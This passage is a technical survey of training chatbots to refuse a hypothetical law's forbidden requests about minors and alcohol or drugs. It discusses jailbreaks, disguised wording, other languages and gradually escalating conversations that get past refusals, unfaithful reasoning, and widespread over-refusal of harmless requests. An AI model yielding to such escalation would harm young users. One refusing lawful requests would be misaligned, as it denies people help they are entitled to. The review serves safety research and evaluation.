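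Guan and colleagues report that the method made the models harder to jailbreak while also reducing over-refusals. They trained versions with safety data in the supervised stage only, the reinforcement learning stage only, both or neither, and found that both stages contributed. To test generalisation, they trained a version whose safety data contained only unencoded English requests. It still coped well with encoded jailbreaks and with jailbreaks in other languages. This is encouraging for a company whose teenage users write in Spanish or swap letters for numbers. But the model had already studied the policies involved, so the test doesn't show that a model can apply a prohibition it has never seen.

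Studies of smaller, openly available models have had less success. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model before and after two kinds of safety training for reasoning models, SafePATH and STAR-1. Both trained versions refused every harmful request that a long text stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. The refusal rate on a standard set of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

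*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an example close to Article 48. A model trained with STAR-1, which teaches deliberative reasoning, refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". The paper argues that reasoning over external policies can make models too cautious, and that a model's own ability to assess harmful intent is enough. That may be true of general safety, but assessing intent is a poor fit for Article 48, because the legality of a margarita recipe depends on the user's age and location, and a teenager who asks for one may intend no harm.

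Weaker models may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models, which generate the example reasoning, gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests. A small model that learns from a weak teacher will copy some of the teacher's mistakes.

Even a strong model's responses can only be as good as the policy it applies. OpenAI's o3, which belongs to the same o-series, gave inconsistent responses about fireworks, and reasoning more carefully from a policy based on apparent intent wouldn't have corrected them.

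*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) extends the method by having the model reason over past cases as well as rules. A developer could use the borderline questions its lawyers have already decided as these cases. For example, the decision on the question about Saturday's party could help the model answer a later one about staying safe at a music festival.

### Training models to reach legal verdicts

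Two projects have applied reinforcement learning to the text of real laws, though neither trained a chatbot to refuse requests. The first, Context Reasoner by Hu and colleagues, uses 6,348 cases: 3,137 under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), 3,000 under the EU AI Act, and 211 under HIPAA (a US medical privacy law). The model reads a description of an event and decides whether the law prohibits it, permits it or doesn't apply.

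The researchers used about 80% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. They started with OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already trained on 114,000 examples of reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote reasoning for the training cases, and OpenThinker learned to imitate the examples that passed a check. The reasoning also identified the sender, the recipient, the information and the person it was about, because the researchers judged compliance by whether information flows appropriately in its context.

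The researchers then trained the model on the same cases with PPO, rewarding only correct verdicts. The table gives the accuracy on the test cases in percent. The average weights each law equally.

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05 | 76.74 | 47.16 | 70.65 |
| OpenThinker-7B, the starting model | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 |
| After imitation | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 |
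| After PPO | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 |

The headline improvement of 17.64 points is relative to Qwen. OpenThinker's earlier training accounts for 9.06 of those points, imitating DeepSeek-R1 for 7.65, and reinforcement learning for 0.93. Reinforcement learning produced no improvement on the AI Act.

Even the 0.93-point gain is weak evidence. The HIPAA score rose from 86.04% to 88.37%, which corresponds to one more correct verdict (38 instead of 37) in about 43 cases, a fifth of the 211. On the GDPR, the model got about three more cases right out of 628. Because the average gives each law equal weight, the single HIPAA case accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain.

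Of six other Qwen models, PPO raised average accuracy by nearly four points on two small ones compared with imitation alone, left it almost unchanged on one, and lowered it by up to 1.5 points on the other three.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the model hadn't first imitated DeepSeek-R1. Applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised accuracy on the AI Act by 20.34 points, although the result was still well below what imitation achieved. There is little sign that using PPO after imitation made the verdicts on these laws more accurate, but it did improve accuracy on questions about the facts of a case from 71.75% to 75.33%, and on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, from 69.67% to 72.52%.

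The second project aimed to cover situations closer to the everyday use of AI systems. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) arranged the GDPR and the AI Act as trees, from chapters down to individual clauses. For each path from the top of a tree to its lowest level, they gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the text along the path, and the model wrote one prohibited case and one permitted case, with the parties, the facts and the arguments on each side. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, which they split randomly in half for training and testing.

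Three doctoral students rated 50 cases for each law and gave average scores above 95% for fit with the legal text, coherence and relevance to AI safety. They did not separately rate whether each "prohibited" or "permitted" label was correct, although the reward depends on that label.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning on the training cases, then used GRPO with the reward

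R = F × (V + 1/9).

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 10/9 for a correct verdict in the right format, 1/9 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for any output in the wrong format. When every rollout in a group has the right format, GRPO cancels the extra 1/9 by subtracting the group's average reward, so only the verdict affects the update.

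The table gives the accuracy of the resulting model, Compliance Reasoner, in percent. The last column covers only the AI Act's chapter on prohibited practices, which comes closest to a ban on outputs.

| Model | GDPR | AI Act | AI Act, prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 65.42 | 56.41 | 51.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.03 | 59.03 | 52.80 |
| Context Reasoner | 62.85 | 57.24 | 49.60 |
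| Compliance Reasoner after imitation | 75.69 | 63.66 | 59.20 |
| Compliance Reasoner after GRPO | 77.27 | 66.86 | 54.40 |

Here reinforcement learning added 1.58 points on the GDPR and 3.20 on the AI Act, out of total gains of 11.85 and 10.45. Reinforcement learning therefore produced about 35 more correct verdicts among 1,348 test cases, which is better evidence than the four more in Context Reasoner. But in the chapter on prohibited practices, accuracy fell after GRPO to 54.40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That chapter has about 125 test cases, too few to show clearly that either the fall or the small lead over guessing is more than chance.

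The paper also reports a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its GRPO results match those of the main model to two decimal places in every chapter. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the replication can't support the main result.

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the AI Act cases but classified only 59.03% of them correctly, possibly because many of the labels are wrong or debatable. If so, a model trained on the cases might improve by learning how DeepSeek-V3.1 tends to write prohibited and permitted cases, as well as by learning law. Cases written by human lawyers would be a better test.

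Context Reasoner's scores also cast doubt on whether a model trained to reason about a law can apply it to unfamiliar cases. Context Reasoner was trained on the GDPR and the AI Act, yet it scored about the same as the untrained Qwen3-8B on these new cases under the same laws. Faulty labels could explain some of this, but Compliance Reasoner scored much higher on the same cases after training on similar ones.

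The researchers then took requests and answers from four existing collections of ordinary safety data and had Compliance Reasoner assign each to a chapter of the two laws. It did so for 80% to 84% of them. Under the AI Act, it assigned most to the chapter on prohibited practices or to chapter 13. Chapter 13 contains final provisions, such as amendments to other regulations, although the researchers describe it as covering penalties. It does not cover which outputs are harmful, so assignments to that chapter show little legal understanding.

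Compliance Reasoner also used the collections to generate new legal cases, which the students again rated highly. But the researchers tested only other models on those cases, and they did not test whether Compliance Reasoner had become better at recognising or refusing the original harmful requests. The experiment shows that the model can turn safety data into legal cases, which could be useful for training, but not that its legal training makes it behave more safely.

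### From a verdict to a refusal

Suppose a developer trained a model in the same way on Article 48. The developer might give the model the case "A chatbot told a 16-year-old in New York which shops skip identity checks" and reward the verdict "prohibited". This makes the model more likely to give that verdict on that case, but doesn't directly make it less likely to name the shops when a 16-year-old asks. The two tasks use the same weights, so training on one could affect the other, but the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain. The correct verdict was "permitted" in half of Compliance Reasoner's training cases, so its reward doesn't favour refusal in general.

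Deliberative alignment avoids this problem because its reward depends on the answer the user would receive. Its results show that OpenAI could train models to reason about a policy and follow it, but not that training on verdicts alone would have been enough.

Some evidence suggests that learning to make one kind of judgment helps a model make another. RSafe, which other researchers designed to judge whether content is safe, scored about three points higher than Qwen3-8B on the AI Act cases and 2.6 points higher on the GDPR cases, though it too was only giving verdicts.

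Models may not act on what they infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that safety-trained models refused explicitly harmful requests much more reliably than requests whose harmful aim they had to infer. A teenager who asks about nearby shops, then self-checkouts, then identity checks would present the same difficulty. Some Chinese models make the opposite error and refuse requests they have correctly classified as permissible.

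A developer can measure the gap between a model's legal judgment and its behaviour by using each test request twice, once as a case to judge and once as a message to answer. Suppose a model recognises 950 of 1,000 forbidden requests as forbidden. When answering, it refuses 900 of those 950 and 10 of the other 50. It misses 90 refusals, 50 of them on requests it had judged correctly. Better legal training could at most prevent the other 40. To prevent the 50, the developer needs to reward the model's answers.

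A model that only gives verdicts can still be useful as a filter or as the grader for a chatbot's rollouts, because the service or the training algorithm then acts on the verdict. But it would need to be much more accurate than Compliance Reasoner, which has 66.86% accuracy on the AI Act and so would give the wrong verdict on about one case in three.

### Whether the written reasoning controls the answer

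A chain of thought can cite the right clause without being the reason for the answer. Neither Context Reasoner nor Compliance Reasoner rewarded sound reasoning during reinforcement learning. Context Reasoner gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict even if the model had misread the law, and Compliance Reasoner added only a check on format. With two possible verdicts, a model that guesses will be right about half the time, and the update will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

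*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and estimates whether it is about to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimated chance of refusal stayed high during the chain of thought, then dropped sharply just before the answer. This suggests that these models recognised harmful requests but still failed to refuse them.

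The probe was more than 95% accurate on validation data, but it may have partly learned to detect whether a request is harmful, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of non-refusal came from harmless ones. Training it also on harmful requests that the model answered would help to separate refusal from harmfulness.

A developer can test the connection more directly by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. For the delivery question, it could replace "the advice would help a minor obtain beer" with "the advice would not help anyone obtain beer". If the model still refuses at the same rate, that sentence probably wasn't controlling the answer. The developer could also remove the chain of thought and see how often the model still refuses.

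A refusal that doesn't depend on the written reasoning can still comply with Article 48, since the statute restricts the chatbot's outputs. But the developer taught the model to reason so that it would answer unfamiliar requests correctly, and would then have less reason to expect that it will. The developer also shouldn't give an auditor the chain of thought as proof of why the chatbot refused.

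## Forbidden requests that the training did not contain

A developer can train on only a small fraction of the questions teenagers will ask, so a chatbot's compliance with Article 48 depends mostly on how it handles questions it was not trained on. Suppose the training set contained English questions about careless shops, home brewing and cannabis, each complete in a single message. A forbidden request could differ from these in at least five ways.

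| What is new | Example from a 16-year-old | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Where would someone my age have no trouble getting a six-pack?" | Recognise a familiar request without the familiar words |
| Language | The question about careless shops, in Polish | Apply in Polish a rule it learned in English |
| Instance of the category | How to get a drug that no training request mentioned | Work out that the rule covers this drug |
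| Route to the request | Harmless questions about local shops that gradually lead to which ones skip ID checks | Judge the conversation as a whole |
| Surroundings | "Plan my birthday party: music, food, games and where to get the beer" | Leave out the beer and plan the rest |

To test how a model handles forbidden requests that its training did not contain, researchers leave a category or language out of the training data and then measure how often the model gives forbidden answers to requests of that kind. Most of these experiments start with a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. That earlier training may have covered the omitted category, in which case the results look better than they would for a new legal restriction.

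### A new subject

The clearest evidence comes from *Safety for Whom?* by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to refuse only requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda aimed at a particular group, and then tested it on other kinds of harmful request. They used 40,293 political manipulation requests to train Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, to imitate refusals that it had mostly written itself. The test requests came from three general collections of harmful requests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

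The model's refusal rate for political manipulation rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On the general collections, unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the new training had covered only politics.

The most likely explanation for this apparently excellent generalisation is that the model became more willing to refuse almost anything suspicious. The same model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 2% before training. López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate the gain in safety from the rise in over-refusal. They adapted their method from ThinkSafe, which trains on harmful requests of many kinds. ThinkSafe's published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three collections, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest.

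The researchers also tested boundary pairs from a separate source, with 1,539 requests on each side. Adding similar pairs to the training data made the model much better at answering the lawful halves, but the share of forbidden halves it failed to refuse rose from 8.12% to 12.28%. Some of the model's apparent skill at refusing unseen forbidden requests had evidently come from refusing similar lawful ones too.

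For Article 48, a model trained only on questions about alcohol might refuse to explain how to get an unfamiliar drug, but also refuse the question about a missed dose of prescribed ADHD pills for the same reason. The experiment on politics doesn't show how well a model applies a rule learned on one substance to another, which is a much smaller step than from propaganda to weapons. A developer could measure this by leaving every cannabis question out of a trial training run and testing the model on a few hundred boundary pairs about cannabis. It could then repeat the trial with another substance left out, and train the final model on all the substances.

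The model may also fail to recognize the name of a drug that first appeared after the developer collected the training data, however well it has learned the rule. The operator would have to supply the missing information, for example by adding the drug's name to the system prompt.

### New wording

Models trained to imitate short refusals do badly when a forbidden request is worded very differently from those in training, even though the unchanged subject and rule should make it easier to handle. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 forbidden requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of plainly worded forbidden requests. On four kinds of disguised request that were absent from the training data, it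 gave harmful answers 45.5% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind, and 61% on average.

More data of the same sort didn't solve the problem. When trained on only 800 forbidden and 2,500 ordinary requests, the model had failed on 7.5% of the plain requests and 58% of the disguised ones. The larger set halved the failures on plain requests but slightly increased those on disguised ones. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the average failure rate on disguised requests fell only from 77% to 69%.

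These tests use wording that people designed to get past refusals. The question about the six-pack is an ordinary paraphrase, which a model would probably handle better. A developer would need to test ordinary paraphrases separately, using ones written by people who haven't seen the training set, preferably including some teenagers.

### Other languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) trained models in some languages and tested them in others. It started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other people had removed most of the refusals, and used DPO to restore them. Each training pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer to the same forbidden request. There were 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages, and the test had 1,400 forbidden requests in each language.

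The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful. The higher-resource languages, for which developers have more text, were English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
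| None | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| All except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Training in English alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. However, the larger model still failed on 19.80% of Slovenian requests after English-only training, compared with 1.47% after training in all twelve languages. The researchers conclude that English alone isn't enough. But the smaller model did better in the lower-resource languages after English-only training than after training in all twelve. When the researchers trained it on one language at a time, English also gave the lowest failure rates overall.

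Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The twelve-language set was twelve times as large as the English one, so the larger model may have benefited from the extra examples as well as the extra languages. The original Llama models had also had safety training before somebody removed their refusals, and restoring a behaviour in Slovenian may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

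Spanish matters more than Slovenian to a New York operator. After English-only training, the models gave harmful answers to just 0.43% and 0.21% of Spanish requests.

Failure rates can be much higher in languages further from English. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training in higher-resource languages alone left Qwen3-8B with failure rates of 5.88% and 23.39% on two multilingual collections. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same model's results by language for several training methods. In Swahili, the model failed on about 95% of requests in one collection before training. After supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, it failed on between 94.9% and 97.8% across both collections. These rates may partly reflect how the judge scored Swahili answers, since the rate for Javanese was only about 20% before training. In Bengali, which many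 New Yorkers speak, supervised fine-tuning cut failures from 22% to 9% in one collection but left them at about 22% in the other.

One possible cause of the missed refusals is that the model processes harmful requests differently in different languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection between the model's internal representations of requests in low-resource languages and the representations that separate harmful from harmless requests in English. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that this mismatch is the cause.

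Reinforcement learning may carry over to other languages somewhat better, but the main evidence isn't about refusals. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers nine models and 11 training languages, and reports that GRPO in one language often substantially improved performance in others. Training directly in lower-resource languages remained important, and some combinations of model and language got much worse at certain tasks even though the average improved. An operator should test each language its users write in rather than rely on an average across languages.

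### Conversations that approach the request gradually

A model can refuse a forbidden question at first and still answer it a few messages later. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations about people treating themselves with medicines, a subject close to that of Article 48. Across the models, 26.4% of first answers, 63.0% of second answers and 53.1% of third answers were unsafe. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one.

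A test of only the first turn can rank models in the wrong order. One model's first answer was unsafe in 25.8% of conversations, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But 96.2% of its conversations that started safely later included an unsafe answer, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models were more cautious about questions on obtaining medicines, though they still gave unsafe replies to 21.5% of those that followed a safe first answer.

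*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety began to decline around the third or fourth turn and continued to fall, but more slowly, after that. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the lowest rate of safe responses, at 15%. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), conversations that began with a firm refusal ended up about as harmful as those that didn't. The paper calls the strength of the first refusal a poor guide to the safety of the whole conversation, although in its regression, safer first answers predicted safer conversations to some extent.

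Length alone may not make a model less likely to refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates in single exchanges with those in longer runs, in which models carried out tasks with software tools. Across eight models, the rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points, with four models refusing more often in the longer runs and four less often. The paper treats the comparison as indicative only, because the two tests weren't fully matched. The tasks also came from AgentHarm, a test in which the harmful goal is clear from the start. A teenager who works up to the question about careless shops reveals the goal only at the end, so the model has less reason to refuse along the way.

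Safety training partly carries over to conversations that begin harmlessly and gradually escalate. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* tested models on such conversations. The original reasoning models gave harmful responses in 52.5% of cases, and three kinds of safety training reduced this to 32.5%, 22.5% and 15%. Even the lowest rate would be a poor result for a company that might pay a penalty per violation.

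The direct remedy is to train on whole conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) did this with GRPO for models that handle both images and text. It expanded single questions into dialogues of up to ten turns, and reports that the trained models were much safer in long conversations and still performed well on single questions. For Article 48, the developer would let the model write every answer in the conversation about shops, self-checkouts and ID checks, and have the grader judge the answers together. This takes more compute than scoring single answers, because each rollout is several times as long.

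### A forbidden part in a lawful task

Most of the request for a birthday plan is lawful. A model could fail by saying where to get beer or by refusing to plan the party at all.

Evidence from tool use suggests that models are less careful when a request looks like routine work. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 on requests that involved retrieving web pages with a tool. Depending on the model, they called the tool for 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests, and 36.5% to 77.9% of the responses after such a call were harmful. They called the tool for at least 93% of benign requests, so they did distinguish between the two kinds of request to some extent.

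This is only indirect evidence about the party plan. The paper tested commercial models whose training data isn't public, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the training included similar requests. The harmful requests were also harmful as a whole, whereas in the party plan the model has to separate one item from the rest.

A developer can test how the model handles mixed requests by taking 500 lawful tasks, such as plans, translations and stories, and adding a forbidden item to a copy of each. The grader should check separately whether the answer leaves out the forbidden item and whether it completes the rest of the task. With a single label of "refused" or "answered", a good party plan without beer would get the same label as one that tells a 16-year-old where to buy beer.

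### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

People often cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) as evidence that reinforcement learning handles new situations better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers trained models on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use left and right. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rules, while SFT made it worse.

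These tasks are weak evidence about refusals. A program can check a sum or a route exactly, but a grader that has to decide what counts as "facilitate" will sometimes be wrong. The prompts also include the current rule, while nothing in a teenager's question indicates that it falls under Article 48. Most importantly, a model can earn the full reward on every forbidden request by refusing, whereas it can't win the card game by declining to play. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a model that refuses new forbidden requests only because it refuses nearly everything.

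In an earlier comparison by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), models trained with reinforcement learning also did better on unfamiliar inputs, though their answers were less varied. The comparison only covered summarising texts and following instructions.

Direct comparisons on safety are less conclusive. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the benefits of supervised fine-tuning depend heavily on how well the examples match the model. Training on the STAR-1 examples made a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 much safer but helped an IBM Granite model less. This is probably because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples, so they resembled what the derived model would have said. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own answers.

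*AlphaAlign* (2025) also favours reinforcement learning, and claims that a simple, checkable safety reward improved resistance to unseen jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) favours supervised training instead, arguing that the training set can include diverse examples of harmful behaviour and so prepare the model for unseen ones. This isn't a strong argument against reinforcement learning, which can use equally diverse requests.

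Some of the advantage may not need reinforcement learning. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced helpful answers from an outside source with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, even though they still trained the model by imitation.

In the most detailed recent comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, and the second added written reasoning before each answer. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains the model to imitate a preferred answer while lowering the odds of a rejected one. They tested the models on 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, 420 requests from StrongREJECT and the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. The table gives percentages averaged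 over the three models.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 57.0 | 7.9 |
| Imitating answers | 42.4 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| Imitating reasoning and answers | 40.2 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 1.7 | 32.7 |

Training the models to imitate only answers gave the worst results on all three measures. The models refused about half of the harmless requests and still failed to refuse over 40% of the adversarial ones, so a model can refuse many harmless requests and still not reliably refuse unfamiliar forbidden ones. Written reasoning reduced over-refusal the most, especially in Gemma, which refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests. ORPO led to the fewest missed refusals.

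One possible reason is that ORPO shows the model what a bad answer looks like, as reinforcement learning also does. But the paper doesn't isolate this effect. Both imitation methods used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, while ORPO needed paired answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety data. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Janiak and others, which found that ORPO generalised worst on safety.

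They left out online reinforcement learning because its new rollouts would have changed the training data as well as the objective. Their results therefore can't show whether GRPO would handle the question about the delivery driver better than ORPO. A company could find out by training the same model with each method, using the same requests and grader, and comparing the errors on held-out boundary pairs.

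### What the model may have learned

**A general tendency to refuse.** A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads a request. Researchers can average the activations over requests the model refuses, and separately over requests it answers. The difference between the two averages is called a refusal direction, and adding a multiple of it to the activations usually makes the model refuse more. If many kinds of refusal share a direction, training the model to refuse a new category of request might mostly connect those requests to a mechanism that already exists.

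*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this sharing goes. Models decline some questions because they don't know the answer and others because a rule forbids answering. The researchers built 213 sets of four similar prompts, each with one prompt of each kind and a matching answerable version of both. A set like these might contain requests for the address of a shop that doesn't exist, the address of a real shop, the name of a shop that skips ID checks and the name of one that checks carefully.

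In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score about 0. The paper also reports that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto their shared direction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows from the cosine c by the formula

projection = √((1 + c)/2),

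and two unrelated directions would still score 0.71.

The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions was also 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The two kinds separated sharply only in the last layers of the model. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first settles on refusing and then specifies the reason.

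If this is right, training on Article 48 could strengthen the shared part and make the model refuse harmless questions, or claim not to know things it knows. It would also help explain why training on political manipulation had such broad effects. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found a similar limit without changing the weights. Adding a suitable direction made a model refuse up to 72% of political requests and modestly increased other refusals, but aiming for 100% made it refuse most general requests too.

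A single direction probably doesn't explain all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 categories of refusal, each of which covers many subjects. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) claims that models use a common mechanism to produce different types of harmful answer. The researchers used one type of harmful request to identify weights, removed those weights, and tested the effect on another type, after checking that the two sets didn't overlap. If the mechanism is shared, training a model not to help with alcohol might also make it less likely to help with a drug that the training didn't cover.

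**Surface cues.** A model might instead learn to associate certain words with refusal. Wang and colleagues found that their refusal-trained model represented plainly worded forbidden requests very differently from ordinary requests, but did not clearly separate disguised forbidden requests from ordinary ones.

They argue that the model had the knowledge to recognise the disguised requests but did not use it. When they sampled 64 answers to each request and counted only the best one, the average failure rate on the four disguised kinds fell from 61% to 18%. This shows that the model could refuse, but not necessarily that it understood why. A model that refused at random in 5% of its answers would refuse at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time.

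Their second result is more persuasive. They trained the same model on the same forbidden requests but added reasoning before each refusal, and the average failure rate for a single answer fell to 16%. Since the requests were the same, the model must have been able to learn more from them than short refusals had taught it. Some of the improvement could still have come from GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning and may have passed on its own knowledge.

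Once an answer begins with "I can't help with that", it will naturally continue as a refusal, so training can achieve a high reward mainly by making those opening words likely. The training may barely change the probability of a shop's name appearing later in an answer that starts differently. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research on such "shallow" alignment, which found that safeguards could depend on only the first few tokens.

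*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* traced the drop in the reasoning models' refusal signal just before the answer to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of these heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the examples with the largest drop, which improved safety about as much with less than 2% of the usual training data. A developer preparing for Article 48 could measure the same drop to find forbidden drug and alcohol questions that trigger the refusal signal but that the model is still likely to answer.

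The training method affects how the refusal develops inside the model. In Llama and Qwen, Nguyen and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after ORPO or imitation of answers alone, but rose gradually through the network after training with written reasoning. In Gemma trained with reasoning, strengthening the signal in the layers where it was already strongest cut harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points when they strengthened it in the layers that most directly affected the final refusal. This suggests that some missed refusals happen because the model fails to recognise the request as forbidden, and that training only the wording of its refusals would not fix them.

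## Lawful requests refused, and other changes outside the forbidden category

Training a model to refuse forbidden requests usually makes it refuse some lawful ones as well. When a 16-year-old asks which shops near her sell phone chargers, Article 48 doesn't forbid an answer, but her question shares most of its words with the one about shops that don't check ID. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, cite an earlier comparison of 32 leading models, which found that safer models tended to over-refuse more often (rank correlation 0.89).

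### How harmless wording becomes a cue

A forbidden request usually contains harmless parts. For example, "Which shops near me sell beer without checking ID?" contains the words "shops near me", which also appear in thousands of lawful questions. The training algorithm makes refusal more likely for the request as a whole, without identifying which part made it forbidden. If nearly every training request about nearby shops ends in a refusal, the words "shops near me" will themselves make refusal more likely.

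In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues refusal triggers. They extracted these triggers by having GPT-4o list the harmless events in each forbidden training request and then rewrite the request, removing only the harmful content. For example, a request for the steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They then had GPT-4o answer the rewritten request, and repeated the extraction if it refused.

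A version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed refused 3.63% of the resulting test requests before training. After supervised fine-tuning on forbidden requests alone, it refused all the test requests, and after training that also included harmless examples, it still refused 71.37%. When GPT-4o rewrote the test requests more loosely, dropping some of the original events and objects, the latter rate fell to 45.38%. The model was therefore more likely to refuse a harmless request if it closely resembled a forbidden one from training.

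If resemblance causes the error, a few harmless examples that closely match the forbidden ones should correct it better than many unrelated ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 matched examples, made from the extracted triggers, with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a collection earlier work had used for the same purpose. They repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, using PPO and a rule-based reward. The table gives percentages for the Llama 3 model. The lookalikes are lawful requests that sound dangerous, and the last two columns come from two collections of forbidden requests.

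| Training | Harmless examples | Ordinary chat refused | School maths refused | Lookalikes refused | SorryBench not refused | HEx-PHI not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.00 | 0 | 16.83 | 85.71 | 84.55 |
| Supervised | 22,000 general | 57.22 | 95.75 | 99.85 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Supervised | 248 matched | 21.11 | 0.99 | 59.21 | 7.95 | 2.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22,000 general | 6.67 | 0 | 98.48 | 8.22 | 0.30 |
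| Reinforcement learning | 248 matched | 4.44 | 0 | 57.09 | 25.33 | 9.70 |

With the general examples, supervised fine-tuning produced a model that refused almost every school maths problem. Reinforcement learning avoided this, but its model still refused nearly all of the lookalikes. The matched examples reduced those refusals to 57.09%, a large improvement but still more than three times the rate before training. According to the paper's text, supervised fine-tuning with matched examples brought over-refusal below its starting level, but none of the figures for supervised fine-tuning show this.

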